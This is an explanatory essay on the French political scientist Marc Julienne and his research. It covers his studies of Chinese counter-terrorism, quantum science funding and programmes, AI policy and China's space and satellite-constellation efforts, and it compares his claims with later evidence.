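# Marc Julienne on China's technology strategy: AI, quantum, space and Europe's response

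## Who Marc Julienne is and what his work covers

Marc Julienne is a French political scientist who studies China's foreign and security policy. He directs the Center for Asian Studies at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris. He also teaches the international relations of Northeast Asia at INALCO, the French institute for oriental languages and civilisations. Since 2021 he has written a series of studies on space programmes and on Chinese quantum science. He has written much less about artificial intelligence, and only within work on other subjects.

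Thierry de Montbrial founded Ifri in 1979. The institute answers to no government department and chooses its own subjects, according to the notice at the front of Julienne (2022), *Le rêve quantique chinois*, his long study of Chinese quantum policy. Its money comes largely from private donors, both companies and individuals, and in 2026 it had more than 90 French and international partners. It presents this funding as a guarantee of its independence. It also tells donors that they will better understand geopolitical risk, so the companies that fund it are also part of its audience.

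Before joining Ifri, Julienne worked in French defence research. Inalco's *Marc Julienne, winner of the Irondelle 2021 thesis prize* (2022) gives the dates. He worked at Asia Centre, a Paris research group, in 2013 and 2014, and then at the Foundation for Strategic Research (FRS) for four years. The French defence ministry funded his doctorate from 2016 to 2019, and he was an associate doctoral student at IRSEM, the strategic research institute of the École militaire. He was a visiting fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin in 2015 and at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences in 2017. Ifri hired him as head of China research in 2020, a year before he defended his thesis. He spent time at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) in Taipei in 2023, and by May 2025 ChinaFile listed him as director of the Ifri centre. He trained in politics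 and international relations, and he writes about satellites and quantum computers as an analyst of Chinese policy rather than as an engineer.

### Terrorism, Xinjiang and the security state

His first major subject was terrorism in China and the state's response to it. He began writing about it at Asia Centre, in the French-language bulletin *China Analysis*, whose contributors each summarized and commented on a few recent Chinese texts. Julienne, Wu and colleagues (2014) covered China's role in foreign conflicts in this way, and Julienne added an article on terrorism within China. For that article, he drew on two reports from the state news agency Xinhua, a *Global Times* article, and a legal opinion that the supreme court, the supreme procuratorate and the Ministry of Public Security had just issued jointly.

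Much of the analysis in that article comes from Li Wei, a terrorism specialist at a Chinese institute of international relations, whose remarks Xinhua had reported. Li said the attacks had spread across China from Xinjiang, the north-western home region of the Uyghurs, a Turkic-speaking Muslim people. According to Li, attackers who had once used knives were turning to home-made bombs and suicide attacks, and those who had earlier targeted police and officials had begun to kill ordinary people, including Uyghurs. Li attributed the change to ideology, saying the attackers now wanted a religious state rather than ethnic separation.

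Julienne reports all this without contesting it, but the details he includes show his doubts. He notes that official media first reported two deaths in an attack at Luntai in Xinjiang, then three days later reported 50, including 40 "rioters". The *Global Times* piece on Chinese fighters joining Islamic State disappeared from the paper's website within three days. When Li Wei remarked that the authorities were still testing their measures, Julienne took it as an implicit admission that some did not work. His example is a rule in Liaoning province that required anyone buying matches or a lighter to show identity papers and register, which the authorities dropped after an outcry. The legal opinion called for a strict line between extremism and ordinary religious practice, and Julienne ends by wondering whether such language was wishful thinking that concealed general repression.

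At MERICS he returned to the subject in a four-part series for *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs, written with his colleagues Johannes Buckow and Moritz Rudolf. In *The Terrorist Threat in China* (2015), the three argued that China faced a genuine terrorist threat, that Western countries were reluctant to discuss it, and that Beijing's own policy was feeding it. They described a "vicious circle" in which the government answered unrest with repression, which turned more Uyghurs against Beijing. Beijing kept blaming the violence on one organisation, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, but they saw scattered local groups without a common command and pointed out that nobody had claimed the vast majority of the attacks.

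They acknowledged that outsiders could verify little. Officials released almost nothing, few independent journalists worked in Xinjiang, and the Chinese media offered hardly any verifiable figures, so it was hard to tell terrorism from local revolt or state violence. Even the death tolls varied between publications. The series gives a total of 72 dead in the attacks on Beijing, Kunming and Urumqi in 2013 and 2014, while the figures in Julienne's article from the previous autumn add up to 47. Most of the difference seems to come from the attack at the Kunming railway station, where he had reported eight deaths.

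The second part, The Diplomat's *Beyond Doubt* (2015), argues much as Li Wei does that attacks were spreading geographically, targeting civilians and using more explosives, but here the argument is the authors' own. It also explains why people leaving Xinjiang began going south, through Myanmar, Laos or Vietnam. Central Asian governments were handing undocumented Uyghurs back to China, and Beijing was tightening its western borders. Some of those leaving wanted to join armed groups and others wanted asylum. The whole series makes this kind of distinction, separating Uyghurs who want more autonomy, or simply to practise their religion, from the few who kill.

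Julienne's work on policing and surveillance starts with *How the Chinese Government Fights Terrorism*, a 2015 article he co-wrote for The Diplomat. It traces how counter-terrorism was centralised under a leading group headed by the minister of public security, and then under the National Security Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. It identifies the main instrument as the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force with units that train for hijackings, explosives and hostage-taking. The article calls the result "permanent crisis management" and warns that the draft anti-terrorism law defined terrorism so vaguely, including speech as well as acts, that officials could apply it as they liked.

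The same article reports that Xi wanted the state's surveillance nets to "spread from the earth to the sky", and that in late 2014 the minister of public security announced a surveillance programme using big data, aimed at Uyghur activists and terrorist groups. It also reports that China had more than 30 million closed-circuit cameras, at least 40,000 of them in Xinjiang's streets, public places and mosques. On these figures, Xinjiang had little more than one in a thousand of China's cameras, although it had between one and two per cent of the population and was the region that worried Beijing most. The Xinjiang figure probably counts only some of the cameras there. The article does not cover which data the police collected, who built the software or whether it worked. It uses surveillance as a sign of where policy was heading, and a minister's announcement is decent evidence of that, though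 poor evidence of what the police could do.

Julienne defended his thesis, *Chinese counter-terrorism strategies: reflecting the rise of the security state* (title translated into English), on 27 May 2021 under the supervision of Jean-François Huchet. According to Inalco's summary, he asked what China's handling of terrorism reveals about its political system. He examined Chinese academic writing and law on terrorism, along with securitisation, in which leaders present a problem as a threat to national security, making exceptional measures easier to justify. He then traced the state's responses from the tensions of the 1990s in Xinjiang to the recent campaigns against extremism. He argued that China had come to use counter-terrorism abroad to protect its interests along the New Silk Roads (Beijing's overseas infrastructure programme), to answer accusations of human rights abuses, and to neutralise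 Uyghur communities overseas, which Beijing treated as a threat in their entirety.

He concluded that China had become an outspoken security state, "obsessed with control" and "now committed to a neo-totalitarian path". This is much harsher than the view in the 2015 series that China might become a major partner in the international fight against terrorism. The mass internment of Uyghurs began between the two works, in 2017. A French association for the study of war and strategy awarded the thesis its 2021 Bastien Irondelle prize. The summary covers law, political language and institutions, and does not treat surveillance technology as a separate topic.

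### The technology writing

Ifri published Julienne's first long study of a technology programme, *China's Ambitions in Space*, in January 2021, four months before the defence. *Le rêve quantique chinois* followed in February 2022, in French only, with an English summary. Ifri published two more of his space studies in 2023: *China in the Race to Low Earth Orbit* in April, on Guowang, a planned Chinese constellation of internet satellites, and *Racing to the Moon* in October. *Taiwan's Rising Space Program* came out in November 2024.

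These studies contain his evidence. He also writes shorter policy briefs. *China's Quest for a Quantum Leap* (October 2024), written for the ReConnect China project, ends with advice to European governments. His remarks to journalists are shorter still. When the quantum study appeared, a French press article reposted by obsant.eu quoted him as saying that the central government had put its universities in battle order. The study gives his grounds for that view, which the quote leaves out.

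Only a minority of Julienne's publications are about technology. Ifri's English list of his work has thirty entries between May 2020 and April 2026, some of them co-authored. Six are about a space or quantum programme, and most of the others deal with Taiwan, the Chinese army, Beijing's diplomacy, and French and European policy towards China. An older Ifri profile included counter-terrorism and "China in the space and quantum competition" among his interests. The current profile still includes space, adds Taiwan's space programme, and no longer mentions quantum science or counter-terrorism.

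None of the thirty entries is devoted to AI, and neither profile lists it. His media work in 2025 also dealt with other subjects: the trade truce between Washington and Beijing for the TV channel ARTE, the meeting of Trump and Xi for the radio station France Culture, Taiwan's military preparations for *Les Échos*, and why China's army did not yet equal America's for *Le Point*. On Bluesky that year, Julienne reposted a radio column about the Dutch company ASML investing 1.3 billion euros in Mistral, a French AI start-up.

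This may be partly because other people at Ifri cover the subject. When the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a new AI model in January 2025, Ifri's Geopolitics of Technology Center produced the institute's memo on it, Pajot (2025), *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence* topic page features an October 2026 podcast on AI and nuclear weapons with Héloïse Fayet, who heads the institute's programme on deterrence and proliferation.

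### Four terms

**Disruptive technology** here means technology that could change the balance of economic or military power in a field where ordinary catching up would take decades. A country that is behind in an established technology has to repeat much of what the leaders have already done, while they keep moving. In a new field the leaders' head start is smaller, so a latecomer can hope to arrive first. The summary in Ifri's *China's Quantum Dream* (2022) describes quantum innovations as having the potential to "disrupt the global balance of power". But the French academy of technology, Académie des technologies (2024), judged that China's current innovations were less about disruption than about "catching up" with its Western competitors.

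A **five-year plan** sets out the Chinese state's national priorities for the next five years. Separate plans cover particular fields, such as science, and ministries and provinces write their own to match. For outside researchers, a plan is good evidence of what the leadership wants and how it ranks different fields, but they need budgets, contracts and results to tell whether the money arrived or the technology worked.

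**Military-civil fusion** is the policy of tying civilian research and industry to the needs of the armed forces. Julienne dates its launch under Xi Jinping to 2015. A university laboratory or private company may share its findings, staff or equipment with the military, which can also draw on civilian suppliers. A European physicist who works with a civilian Chinese laboratory may therefore be helping a military programme without knowing it. This concern is also why Julienne, in the 2024 brief, advises Europeans to examine any quantum partnership with China carefully. He cites the technology's military potential and the central role of the Party and the state in the industry.

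**Export controls** are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. Companies need a licence to export these items, which the government can refuse. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and American suppliers need a licence to send them goods that they could otherwise sell freely. A Chinese laboratory on the list may therefore have to find an instrument elsewhere, build it at home or do without. China also restricts exports, and in October 2024 Ifri published an analysis of how Europe could respond as China tightened its controls on critical minerals.

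## Plans, budgets and laboratories: his account of Chinese quantum and AI strategy

Julienne's main political claim in *Le rêve quantique chinois* is that China would need several decades to match the American armed forces in size and quality, so Beijing is counting less on that than on one or more disruptive technologies. He names AI and quantum physics among the most promising and says the state is investing massively in both.

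He cites no Chinese document that sets out this choice. His evidence shows only that quantum research ranks very high among Beijing's scientific priorities, and a government can give it that rank while still building up its armed forces in the ordinary way. One of his own examples suggests China was doing both. Xi Jinping, in his televised New Year greetings for 2018, praised progress on the quantum computer alongside China's first home-built aircraft carrier.

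The study concentrates on quantum computing and quantum communication. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. This should make certain calculations far faster, including the factoring of very large numbers, whose difficulty protects much of today's encrypted traffic. Quantum communication is mainly a defence against eavesdropping. In quantum key distribution (QKD), the sender transmits an encryption key as quantum states of light, and anyone who intercepts the key disturbs it in a way the two parties can detect. The message itself travels over an ordinary channel.

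### What the plans rank and what Xi admitted

Julienne first cites the five-year plan for science and technology that the State Council published in 2016. It included quantum communication and computing among its top three research priorities. It listed the quantum computer second among disruptive technologies, after mobile internet and before AI, and listed quantum control and quantum information second among 13 strategic scientific questions. The 2017 national plan for AI linked the two fields, calling for "intelligent quantum computing" that would lead to very powerful quantum AI.

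Julienne assumes, without arguing for it, that a technology's place in a list shows its priority. Later plans make that reading look reasonable, though AI has since moved ahead of quantum. According to MERICS, the five-year plan for 2021–2025 listed quantum information second among the frontier fields, behind AI and ahead of semiconductors. Cheung (2026) reports in *Decade of Policy Support Drives Quantum Breakthroughs* that it is second again, out of eight, in the plan Beijing released in March 2026.

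The most useful text Julienne found is Xi's speech to a Politburo study session on 16 October 2020. Xi called quantum technology very important for national security and praised Chinese scientists, but acknowledged "many shortcomings". He listed weak points in independent innovation, fundamental breakthroughs and the security of industrial supply chains, along with international risks. This public list of faults is more informative to an outsider than the praise, which is routine for priority programmes in China. Xi raised the concern about supply chains a year before Washington put leading Chinese quantum organisations under export controls.

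### The laboratories, the firms and the army

Julienne places the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) at the centre of the country's quantum research. The university is in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, and comes under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. When Julienne wrote, its quantum department had 55 senior researchers and 171 doctoral students. More than half of the senior researchers had done part of their training abroad, often in Germany or Austria. The department's head, Pan Jianwei, earned his doctorate in Vienna under Anton Zeilinger, worked in Heidelberg on a European Union fellowship, and returned to China in 2008.

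Many of the companies on the map grew out of this university. In 2009, USTC researchers founded QuantumCTek, which makes quantum communication equipment, and Pan owned 11 per cent of it. In 2017, two USTC professors started Origin Quantum, which makes quantum computers. Alibaba ran a joint laboratory with the Academy of Sciences. Outside Hefei, the main centres were Tsinghua University and an academy that the city of Beijing set up in 2017.

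The army has its own quantum researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, but Julienne judged that it did not yet look like a central player. He suggests this was because the technology was immature and expensive and specialists were scarce, so the authorities preferred to concentrate resources in a few universities. He also thinks it reasonable to assume that the army's university and USTC work closely together, given the policy of military-civil fusion. Firmer evidence than the policy is that both belong to the same official research centre for quantum information. USTC has also signed agreements with two state defence groups, including a naval shipbuilder that agreed to set up three joint laboratories for quantum navigation, communication and detection.

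Julienne is careful about military claims. The defence electronics company CETC announced in 2016 that it had tested a quantum radar with a range of 100 kilometres, supposedly able to detect stealth aircraft. Julienne notes that CETC published neither a scientific article nor data, and that most specialists doubt such a radar would work, including the American who first developed the theory. He sees the army as a secondary player, but this view may be becoming outdated. Cheung reports that in January 2026 the army's Information Support Force announced that it was developing more than ten types of experimental equipment combining quantum technology and supercomputing for the battlefield.

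### How much China spends

Julienne used the science ministry's annual reports to add up funding for one programme, the "key special project" on quantum control and quantum information. His total for 2016 to 2020 is 1.35 billion renminbi, about 176 million euros. The 2017 amount was unavailable, so he estimated it from the number of projects that year and the average grant in the other years. Annual funding fell quickly. The ministry provisionally planned 125 million renminbi for 2020 but finally set 91 million, about a third of the five-year average. He suggests that the ministry spent heavily at the launch and then slowed down because earlier projects were still running.

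Julienne's project figures do not add up. He counts 87 projects launched from 2016 to 2019, 31 of them for young researchers, but says that the ministry funds at most ten a year, with a ceiling of 50 million renminbi, apparently for each. That would allow only 40 projects in four years, and there are 56 even without those for young researchers. The limit of ten may have applied to each of the programme's six research fields, or to one year's call, but he does not explain. Either count is compatible with the total funding. Without the 2020 money, the average is about 14 million renminbi per project for 87 projects and about 31 million for 40, both below the ceiling. The discrepancy has some bearing on the total, because the estimate for 2017 depends on a count of projects.

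Julienne says the programme does not include the quantum satellite, the budgets of the Academy of Sciences and the universities, or spending by the army, the provinces and private companies. Some reports put state investment at 10 billion dollars, but he objects that they give no source, method, period or breakdown. He still concludes that Chinese investment is probably among the largest in the world, given the large number of programmes and the leadership's strong interest.

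The 176 million euros cannot support that conclusion. The same study puts the French state's share of France's five-year quantum plan at more than a billion euros, almost six times as much. But according to MERICS, construction of the national quantum laboratory in Hefei alone began with 7 billion renminbi, five times Julienne's programme total. His inference is therefore plausible, but only because of spending that he did not include.

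Julienne was right to distrust the figure of 10 billion dollars. The Wire China (2025), a magazine on the Chinese economy, traces it to reports about the Hefei laboratory and cites a provincial government release that put the first phase of construction at less than 1 billion. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, could not find the larger number in Chinese-language media and suspected a translation error. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and English by thousands, which makes tenfold errors easy. Lu Chaoyang, one of Pan's leading colleagues, said in 2021 that Google alone might be investing more than all of China, but he was also complaining about delayed funding, so he had a reason to make the sum sound small. A French specialist told the magazine that consultants who publish estimates of 15 billion dollars or more may have the opposite incentive, since a large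 Chinese budget helps to justify American spending. MERICS uses a figure of about 15 billion and concedes that the exact size is in question.

### Two computers and one calculation each

In December 2020, Pan and Lu's team announced that a machine called Jiuzhang had achieved "quantum advantage", meaning that it had done something beyond the practical reach of an ordinary computer. Jiuzhang computes with photons, or particles of light. Its task, called boson sampling, was to send photons through an optical network and record where they came out, a pattern that is extremely hard to calculate on an ordinary computer. Jiuzhang took 200 seconds, while the team estimated that one of the world's fastest supercomputers would need 2.5 billion years.

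The second machine, Zuchongzhi, followed in mid-2021. It had 66 qubits made from superconducting circuits, which must be kept close to absolute zero. It ran the same kind of test Google had used for its 53-qubit Sycamore processor in 2019, and finished in a little over an hour a task estimated to take a classical supercomputer at least eight years.

Julienne, who consulted Pierre Lemonde, a physicist at the French national research centre CNRS, gives two reasons to discount these comparisons. They leave out the high error rates of qubits and decoherence, the destruction of a quantum state by contact with its surroundings. Each machine was also judged only on the calculation its makers had programmed it to perform, which has no scientific or practical use. He expected useful quantum computers to take several more decades.

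The English summary on Ifri's website refers to China "reaching" quantum advantage, while the French summary refers to China *announcing* that it had done so. The caveats appear only in the full French text.

### Why the Beijing–Shanghai line needs relays

Julienne considers China the clear leader in quantum communication. His main example is the line between Beijing and Shanghai, which opened in September 2017 and carries government, financial and defence information over more than 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre. He explains why the line is less secure than its reputation suggests.

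Glass fibre absorbs light, and the loss compounds with distance. About 1 per cent of photons survive 100 kilometres, so the share surviving *d* kilometres is 0.01 raised to the power *d*/100. About 4 per cent survive 70 kilometres, which is a usable share, but only one in 10⁴⁰ survives 2,000 kilometres. A source emitting a billion photons a second would have to run for far longer than the age of the universe before one was likely to arrive.

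Ordinary telecommunications solve this with amplifiers, but these don't work on the quantum signal because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, which is also what makes the key safe from spies. The line therefore has 32 relays, one roughly every 70 kilometres. Each relay turns the key back into ordinary data and encodes it again for the next stretch. A spy on the fibre would be detected, but someone who controlled a relay could read the key, so security at the relays depends on guards and trust.

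A satellite can avoid the limits of fibre, because light weakens much less in open space. China launched Mozi, also called Micius, for this purpose in August 2016. At first Mozi was a trusted relay that held the keys. In 2020 the team used it to send pairs of entangled photons, whose properties remain linked at any distance, to two ground stations 1,120 kilometres apart. The satellite did not hold the key, so the users no longer had to trust whoever owned it. This method was much slower, producing 0.1 bits a second, against 1,000 when the satellite acted as a relay. Mozi covers a given area for about six minutes per pass, which at that rate yields some 36 bits, far fewer than the 256 in a standard strong encryption key.

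### Chinese quantum technology in 2026

China still leads in quantum communication. Its national network had grown to more than 10,000 kilometres by August 2025, reaching 80 cities in 17 provinces, according to *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici, 2025), a staff report for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The relays remain the network's weak point. Earlier this year, Cheung reports, Pan's team distributed keys over more than 60 miles of fibre using a method that stays secure even if someone has tampered with the equipment at either end. That is a record for the method, but a line from Beijing to Shanghai would still need relays. Pan's group is also working on quantum repeaters, which would pass on a quantum state without reading it. It plans to launch a satellite around 2027 into an orbit more than 35,000 kilometres up, where it could cover a far larger area than Mozi.

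Progress in quantum computing is harder for outsiders to judge. CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* says that the 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0 and the 504-qubit Tianyan-504 reportedly rival Google's and IBM's machines, but that no third party has verified this. Qubit counts are also a poor guide to performance without error rates. The Wire China reports that Brian Siegelwax, who tests quantum computers for a newsletter, found more errors and fewer connections between qubits on Origin Quantum's 72-qubit Wukong than on other systems. Still, there are signs of a market. In October 2025 the makers of Hanyuan-1, a 100-qubit neutral-atom machine, delivered one to a subsidiary of the state company China Mobile and had an order from Pakistan.

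According to Ifri's summary, Julienne argued in his October 2024 brief that the industry lacked strong private investment and relied heavily on the state, and that tension with the United States could cut China off from essential technologies. More money has come in since. Cheung puts the sector's cumulative financing at 11.2 billion renminbi by mid-March 2026, a fifth of it raised in the previous three months. But a Beijing municipal fund and an arm of a state bank led one of the largest recent rounds, which fits Julienne's point about reliance on the state. Alibaba and Baidu had both closed their quantum laboratories in 2023. They were two of only about 14 private companies that ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024) considered significant in the field.

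In the 2022 study, Julienne notes that the United States added QuantumCTek to its export control list at the end of 2021. He places this among measures already covering 5G, semiconductors and Chinese defence companies, all intended to keep China from obtaining equipment that could help it develop technology threatening American security. He does not estimate their effect. In May 2024 the United States added 22 more quantum organisations to the list, including USTC and Origin Quantum.

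The restrictions have encouraged Chinese substitutes. Days after its listing, Origin Quantum announced that it could make a microwave component it had depended on a Japanese supplier for, and Chinese producers now plan to mass-produce the refrigerators that superconducting machines require. It is uncertain how far this substitution has gone. One of Origin's founders says Chinese suppliers provided 80 per cent of Wukong, but Federici finds that Chinese quantum computers still depend heavily on imported cooling, optical and control parts. The isolation Julienne warned about has therefore been partial so far.

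### Can an authoritarian state innovate?

The 2022 study ends with a debate that extends well beyond quantum physics, over whether China can lead in science and technology. On one view, an authoritarian state cannot make real technological leaps. Research needs people who will step outside official ideas, but surveillance and political pressure lead researchers and their managers to avoid risk, since a failure may bring criticism or punishment. China also attracts few foreign scientists, though many of its own return. On the opposing view, China is training more scientists and engineers, improving their skills, filing more patents and raising research budgets, so scientific leadership should follow almost automatically.

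Julienne leans towards the second view, with a reservation. He thinks quantum research shows that China can progress quickly and will probably make breakthroughs. But its scientists had so far stood out for innovative experiments rather than fundamental discoveries, which still came mostly from Europe and North America. Mozi is an example. According to Lemonde, the European Space Agency had turned down a similar mission as lacking scientific ambition, because laboratories on the ground had already demonstrated the physics. Julienne accepts that the satellite produced no fundamental breakthrough, but replies that China was after a technology with strategic uses that Europe later decided it wanted too.

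He also saw a contradiction in Beijing's policy. In May 2021 Xi promised scientists more freedom to choose their technical direction and spend their funds. Yet ideological control had been tightening since 2017, including in universities, and the Party had just reined in the digital industry. Julienne conjectured that the leadership might resolve this contradiction by shielding a few strategic fields from political pressure, as it did with nuclear physics and ballistic missiles under Mao, and that quantum physics would very likely be one of them.

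Later events support only half of this. Quantum scientists do have protected funding and access to the leadership. But MERICS reports that institutions hold the passports of "strategic scientists" and release them only under strict conditions. It also says that Pan, who built his career in Vienna and Heidelberg, reportedly can no longer travel abroad. According to Federici, private companies closed their quantum laboratories, reportedly under government pressure to centralise control. Strategic importance seems to bring both money and restrictions. The restrictions may harm quantum research more than they harmed the nuclear programme, because the field in China grew out of exchange with Europe.

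The comparison with the Mao era is also limited because the bomb was a defined goal that other countries had already reached. Federici thinks China's large state projects may keep succeeding at ambitious but clearly defined goals. A satellite or a 2,000-kilometre cable is such a goal, but a useful quantum computer may not be, because nobody yet knows which type of machine will work best. MERICS is more confident and argues that most of what remains is engineering and funding, which would favour the state. The field's early history also does not fit a purely top-down account. Guo Guangcan, the co-founder of Origin Quantum, spent years on research that many Chinese colleagues dismissed as pseudoscience, and won his first large national grant in 2001 after three rejections.

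### AI, chips and the DeepSeek case

Julienne says little about AI beyond the investment claim and the two plans. He considers quantum physics as strategically important to states as AI, and he mentions semiconductors mainly as a target of American sanctions. Ifri's list of his work includes no study of Chinese rules for algorithms, generative AI or data. His Ifri colleague John Seaman wrote the ReConnect China project's brief on AI standards. That brief, *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU* (Seaman, 2024), presents Chinese and European priorities as diverging.

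Ifri's analysis of DeepSeek is also by a colleague, Benjamin Pajot, who considered the company's R1 model a significant optimisation of existing technology rather than a revolution. DeepSeek saved computing power by dividing the model into specialised parts and activating only those needed for each question. Pajot also doubted the famous training cost of 6 million dollars, which left out data centres, salaries and earlier research. He thought DeepSeek had either managed with the weaker chips that export controls allowed it to buy or secretly obtained better ones, and that in both cases the controls looked less effective than intended. He added that they might still have limited what the company could build.

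Pajot was not writing about Julienne's question, but the DeepSeek case bears on it. DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund, had 143 employees and could afford to do research without chasing profits. Its links to the authorities were unclear, and Pajot thought its success might have surprised Beijing. This makes it quite different from a shielded state laboratory. Political control did not stop the company from building a strong model, although that control was plain in R1's answers about Tiananmen, Taiwan and the Uyghurs. However, DeepSeek's optimisation of existing methods resembles Julienne's description of Chinese quantum science, where he found clever experiments but few fundamental discoveries.

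Chinese AI has kept advancing since then. In Polytechnique Insights' *China* (2026), the political scientist Pierre Sel rates Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, above American ones and notes that they are the most downloaded. He says the remaining gap is in computing power. One American supporter of export controls puts the computing power of Huawei's chips at no more than 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. But Donald Trump has loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a 25 per cent levy. Chinese companies can also train their models in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore.

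## Following programmes over time: his studies of China in space

Julienne has written about space more often than about any other technology. His four space studies date from 2021 to 2024, so readers can now compare some of his expectations with what happened. This is easier for space than for quantum science, because outsiders can count satellites and watch rocket launches, and Beijing announces its target dates years ahead.

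Julienne wrote the first study, *China's Ambitions in Space* (2021), for Ifri as part of its partnership with a German and an Italian institute. *China's Ambitions in Space* describes China as a complete space power, able to reach orbit and explore deep space on its own. In January 2019 China became the first country to land a rover on the far side of the Moon. It sent a mission to Mars in the summer of 2020 and brought lunar samples back to Earth that December. Julienne concluded that China had become a real challenger to the United States, though it still lagged in technology and resources.

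He also expected China to build a space station soon and thought it might be the only laboratory in orbit within a few years. China built the station, and crews have lived aboard continuously since June 2022, according to Secure World Foundation's *Engaging with China on Space Activities*. But the International Space Station, from which China was shut out, is still in orbit.

Julienne thinks three aims drive China's space programme: national development, military power and competition between great powers. The first two date from its beginnings in the 1950s, and he thinks the third has grown stronger in recent decades. Under Xi Jinping, space is supposed to help make China the world's leading technological power by 2049. Chinese specialists' writing supports the emphasis on rivalry. Institut Montaigne's *China's Space Dream* found them "obsessed" with the United States and hardly interested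 in what Europe, India or Japan were doing. The same three aims would fit the American programme fairly well, but the study's account of who makes the decisions is more specific to China.

### Who runs the programme

Julienne considers the China National Space Administration (CNSA), the civilian agency that foreigners deal with, a "store front" for international cooperation. In his view, the real decisions come from SASTIND, the state administration for the defence industry, and from the army, especially its Strategic Support Force, which then handled military space operations. Two state conglomerates, CASC and CASIC, do much of the industrial work. The people who oversee weapons production also oversee the exploration of the Moon, which is a very direct form of military-civil fusion.

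The Space Review, an online magazine on spaceflight, gives CNSA a larger role, as the overseer of most civil projects. It says that the Chinese Academy of Sciences sets its own priorities and that a separate agency for crewed flight answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The formal structure doesn't show how much power CNSA has in practice, but on both accounts the military has authority over part of the programme that most countries would treat as civilian, including the astronauts. Julienne's account is now out of date on one point, because Beijing dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024.

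Julienne wrote that China's military activities in space were mostly unknown, and that this worried other countries, especially after China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and scattered thousands of pieces of debris. The US congressional commission on China (USCC) draws a firmer conclusion in *The Final Frontier* (2025), which puts military gains first among the benefits Beijing seeks and refers in its title to ambitions to "dominate" space. Julienne puts development first and describes a country trying to close a gap while searching for American weaknesses. The 2007 test and the chain of command show that the military aim is serious, but not that it outranks the others, and secrecy makes any ranking partly guesswork.

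Opinions have differed more on the commercial companies. When Julienne wrote, observers had begun to call them China's "new space", after the American start-ups. He thought the comparison was too generous, because the Party kept strict control, the companies barely competed with the state conglomerates, and most of their founders had come from the established aerospace industry or the military.

Later accounts are more positive about the sector. USCC considers it private but state-directed, and counts it as part of a formidable challenge that China built in only ten years. Diallo (2025), in *China's Military-Civil Fusion in Space*, credits military-civil fusion with the rise of private companies, whereas Julienne mostly treats state control as a limit on them. The consultant Blaine Curcio (2025) took a position in between in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*,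 calling the industry "extremely vibrant" but in some ways "tenuous". He attributed its energy to a decade of high-level endorsements, which gave provinces, cities and investors the confidence to back new companies.

None of this contradicts Julienne's view that the state controls the companies. Yang Fang, an academic quoted by The Wire China, says they exist because the state wanted a controlled sector to complement its own. The disagreement is over how much companies can achieve under such control, and the growth since 2021 suggests that Julienne somewhat underrated them. But Beijing gave the job of creating a national satellite network to a new state company.

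### Guowang and the race for low orbit

That company is China SatNet, which the government quietly founded in April 2021 to build Guowang, or "national network". Ifri published Julienne's paper on it, *China in the Race to Low Earth Orbit*, two years later.

Guowang needs thousands of satellites because of its low orbit. A satellite at height *h* can cover at most a share *h*/[2(*R* + *h*)] of the Earth's surface, where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. A geostationary satellite, 35,786 kilometres up, can cover 42 per cent and stays above the same point on the equator, so a handful can serve most of the world. But a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and down, a delay that is awkward in conversation and a bigger problem when controlling a machine. At 550 kilometres the trip takes less than 4 milliseconds, but the satellite can cover only 4 per cent of the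 surface and crosses the sky in minutes, so a terminal on the ground must keep switching between satellites. The operator therefore needs hundreds of satellites for unbroken coverage, and thousands to serve large numbers of users.

China has applied to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, for 12,992 satellites. Julienne notes that the American company SpaceX then had permission for about 1,000 fewer in its Starlink constellation. According to The Space Review's *Developing and testing China's Guowang constellation*, 6,080 will fly at 500 to 600 kilometres and 6,912 at 1,145 kilometres. The trade magazine RF Globalnet (2025), citing Ifri, reports that the lower satellites are for speed and the higher ones for stable, broad coverage and as a reserve.

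Julienne thought the state had created China SatNet to streamline and speed up several scattered projects that had begun since 2018. Two of them, Hongyun and Hongyan, gave way to SatNet's Guowang constellation, according to CircleID. But new rivals then appeared. The largest is Qianfan ("Thousand Sails"), also known as SpaceSail, another state-led project that plans to have 15,000 satellites. MERICS's *Orbital Geopolitics* reports that by January 2026 China had launched 108 satellites for Qianfan and 154 for Guowang, plus 24 Guowang test satellites.

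Progress has also been slow. Guowang's first operational satellites went up in December 2024, and the Indian defence institute IDSA counted about 160 in orbit in April 2026, or 1.2 per cent of the plan. Starlink had roughly 9,000 in October 2025. According to IDSA, Guowang is scheduled to have about 1,300 satellites by 2029, 6,500 by 2032 and all 12,992 by 2034. These steps of 10, 50 and 100 per cent match the ITU's deployment rules, under which an operator that falls behind can lose part of its allocation.

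Guowang has averaged about 120 satellites a year so far. It would need about 310 a year to reach the 2029 figure, then more than 1,700 a year until 2032 and more than 3,200 a year after that. MERICS gives 2030 as the target for the whole constellation, which looks out of reach.

In 2023, Julienne named three obstacles: raising money in a weak economy, an unproven business model, and above all rivalry with the United States. Money now looks like less of a problem. Caixin Global's *China Satellite Investment Soars as SpaceX Sparks Race* (2026) describes considerable capital and policy support for the industry. The business model also looks better, at least for SpaceX, the leader. Caixin puts its 2025 revenue at 15 to 16 billion dollars, with Starlink contributing 50 to 80 per cent, or at least 7.5 billion. But these figures don't show profit, and SpaceX launches its own satellites cheaply.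 Commercial success may matter less for Guowang, since CircleID expects the Chinese constellations to have protected markets.

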